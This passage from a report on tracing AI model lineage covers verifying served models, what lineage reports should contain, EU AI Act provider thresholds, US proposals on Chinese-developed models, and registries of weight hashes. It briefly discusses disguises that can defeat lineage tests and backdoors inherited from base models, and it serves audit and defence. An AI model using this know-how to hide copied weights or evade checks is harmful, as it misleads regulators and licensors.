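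The examiner also has to check that the files contain the model that customers use. It can run the same prompts on the model in the files and on the public service, then compare the token probabilities, allowing for rounding and any instructions the service adds. The queries should come from an ordinary customer account so that the company can't recognise them and send them to a different model. The check covers only the period when the examiner makes the queries.

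### What a lineage report should contain

Someone on the other side of the dispute should be able to repeat the work from the report alone. That requires at least

- the exact version, source, download date and file hashes of both models, and the licence that applied to that version
- the claim under test, such as "these models share weight ancestry", and the other explanations considered, including a common parent or a shared random seed
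- the changes that the method can undo or ignore, and those that could still defeat it
- the scores of unrelated models of similar size and design, and how many separate training runs they represent
- the number of candidate parents the verifier tried before choosing this one
- the result of a second method that uses different evidence
- the code, settings, random seeds and raw scores.

Two methods that share a weak point don't count as separate evidence. AWM and MDIR both begin with the embedding matrices, so an error in matching tokens would affect both. Either is better paired with the robust test, which uses activations from the feed-forward blocks. If two methods disagree, the report should give both results and try to explain the difference, for instance by checking whether the developer replaced one component.

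A verifier who finds no relation should also take a known derivative of the suspected parent, apply the relevant disguises, and show that the method still detects it. If the method misses this derivative, its failure to link the real suspect to the parent is little evidence that they are unrelated. Liu and colleagues distinguish ordinary changes such as fine-tuning from deliberate attempts to evade detection, and the verifier should test the method on both.

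### European rules for modified models

The EU's AI Act applies regardless of what the parent model's licence permits. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of most models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

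A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which a modification crosses if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is classed as posing systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

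Few derivatives reach the threshold. Code Llama was trained on 520 billion further tokens, about 26% of the 2 trillion used for Llama 2. Compute is roughly proportional to tokens for models of the same size, so even this heavy retraining would fall short. A merge needs almost no training compute, so it would practically never qualify. Composer 2 is a rare exception. If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor's own training used three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold.

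Developers who modify a model and qualify as providers under the EU AI Act have to name the parent model in the Commission's template for the public training summary. The Commission can ask for documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, but the Act doesn't provide for routine checks of declared parents against the weights. A false entry could therefore stand until a competitor or researcher challenged it.

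Hiding the parent brings little advantage under these rules, because a developer that claims to have trained a model from scratch presents itself as the provider responsible for all of its training, while one that admits to a small fine-tune may have no duties as a model provider. Lineage evidence would mainly help the Commission spot false documentation. The p-value from a lineage test doesn't measure compute, so it couldn't show whether a modifier had crossed the threshold.

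### Excluding models by country of origin

In the United States, the pressure to trace derivatives comes largely from concern about China. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Their chairmen consider derivatives much harder to locate than telecoms equipment, and found that much of the American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track.

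Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations also include a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the models and other components in a product. Contractors would have to follow these proposals only if Congress or an agency made them binding.

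A ban would need a definition of "Chinese-developed", and one based on weight ancestry would give odd results. A weight comparison would trace DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B to Meta, an American company, even though the training that worries the chairmen took place in China. Conversely, Composer 2's weights go back to an initialisation by Moonshot, a Chinese company, although an American company did most of the training.

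A rule could instead cover any model that a Chinese developer trained at any stage. That would cover both examples, and it fits the chairmen's concern that a derivative carries the original's training and behaviour. It would also require a record of every training stage, since a test that links a suspect model to Llama can't detect DeepSeek's later training unless DeepSeek's version is among the models compared.

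A bill of materials would require disclosure, but the supplier fills it in and may make an honest mistake, as company C would in the earlier example. A contracting agency could reduce this risk by having an examiner compare a sample of the declared models with the main Chinese open-weight families. Without such a check, the inventory would mostly identify companies that weren't trying to hide anything.

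Congress is also considering a softer approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such warnings identify models by name, so a buyer who has heard one about Kimi could still unknowingly buy a renamed derivative.

### Finding products that inherit a flaw

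Tracing is useful for safety even when nobody has broken a licence. If researchers find a hidden backdoor in a base model, they need to warn the people who use its derivatives. Xu and Sheng point out that platforms and regulators often can't attribute harmful behaviour in an online service to a particular model family.

If a parent model has a flaw, lineage tests can produce a list of other models to examine for it. They can't show that each one has the flaw, because further training may have removed it and pruning or merging may have weakened it, so someone has to test every candidate directly. A model with a clean lineage result could still have the flaw if it learned it from the parent's outputs.

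In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google reported more than 100,000 variants of its Gemma models. Comparing all of them with one flawed base takes 100,000 tests, which is feasible with a method that needs only a few matrices. Comparing every variant with every other would take about 5 billion tests. A search should therefore start from the base model and use pairwise comparisons only among the models it finds.

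The licences above contain no general rule requiring a derivative's publisher to pass on a warning about a flaw. The notices help indirectly, because a developer who sees "Built with Llama" knows whose security announcements to follow. For products that run on private servers, investigators depend on the supplier's own inventory or on a regulator with the power to inspect the weights.

### Should lineage records be mandatory?

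Proposals differ in how much they would make mandatory. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the US Commerce Department issue binding security requirements for model repositories, including documentation of where models come from, and proposes a certification scheme for weights. R Street Institute (2025) favours voluntary federal guidelines, risk-based liability shields, and investment in provenance tracking built into the technology. It also supports copyleft licences, which would give developers another reason to trace derivatives because they require derivatives to stay under the same terms.

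The best argument for a registry is that it could supply evidence that weight comparisons lack. Developers could file hashes of their initial weights and of several checkpoints during training. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it can later confirm that they existed when it was filed. In a dispute, the developer would give the weight files to an examiner, who could check them against the hashes and see which model existed first and whether it began from someone else's weights. Huawei could have used such records to answer the accusation about Pangu.

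An examiner can check such files with fairly little computation. An untrained model spreads its predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary, so with 32,000 tokens its average loss is about ln 32,000, or 10.4. A rearranged copy of a trained model would have a far lower loss, so a developer couldn't pass it off as a random starting point. A dishonest developer might file real random weights and switch to a copied model afterwards. To detect the switch, the examiner could rerun a short stretch of training between two filed checkpoints and see whether the result comes close to the second. The rerun requires the training data and the optimiser's state as well as the weights.

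A registry could also hold fingerprints for screening new uploads. Xu and Sheng suggest SimHash, in which each bit records which side of a randomly chosen plane a fingerprint lies on, so similar fingerprints get similar hashes, unlike with an ordinary hash. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the hash similarity to the base model was 0.875 for a quantised copy and 0.500 for a merge. They hash refusal vectors, though, so a registry meant to catch rotated models would need a different fingerprint, such as the singular values of gain-corrected matrix products.

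The burden of filing lineage evidence is a serious objection for small developers, who make most derivatives and often work without pay. For an afternoon's fine-tuning, though, they would only need to name the parent, not file a series of checkpoints. The training software loads the parent checkpoint, so it could fill in the name automatically. A compute threshold like the Commission's would exempt small developers entirely, but it would also exempt nearly every merge and every model whose weights were merely rearranged.

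False accusations would become a problem at this scale. Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million models, so even one false match per 100,000 comparisons would put 29 unrelated models under suspicion for each base model in the registry. An automatic match should therefore be examined more closely with a second method, and the publisher should have a chance to respond before the registry announces anything.

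People who want to hide a parent can also release a model anonymously or from a country that doesn't take part in a registry. No registry would have stopped the anonymous upload of Miqu. Rules for buyers and repositories reach further than rules for publishers, because a government can refuse to buy a product wherever the model was released. An agency could require a supplier to name the parent and let an examiner inspect the weights. This wouldn't affect someone who runs an undeclared derivative privately, but it would cover the contracts that most concern the House chairmen. Small developers who sell nothing to the government would have no paperwork.
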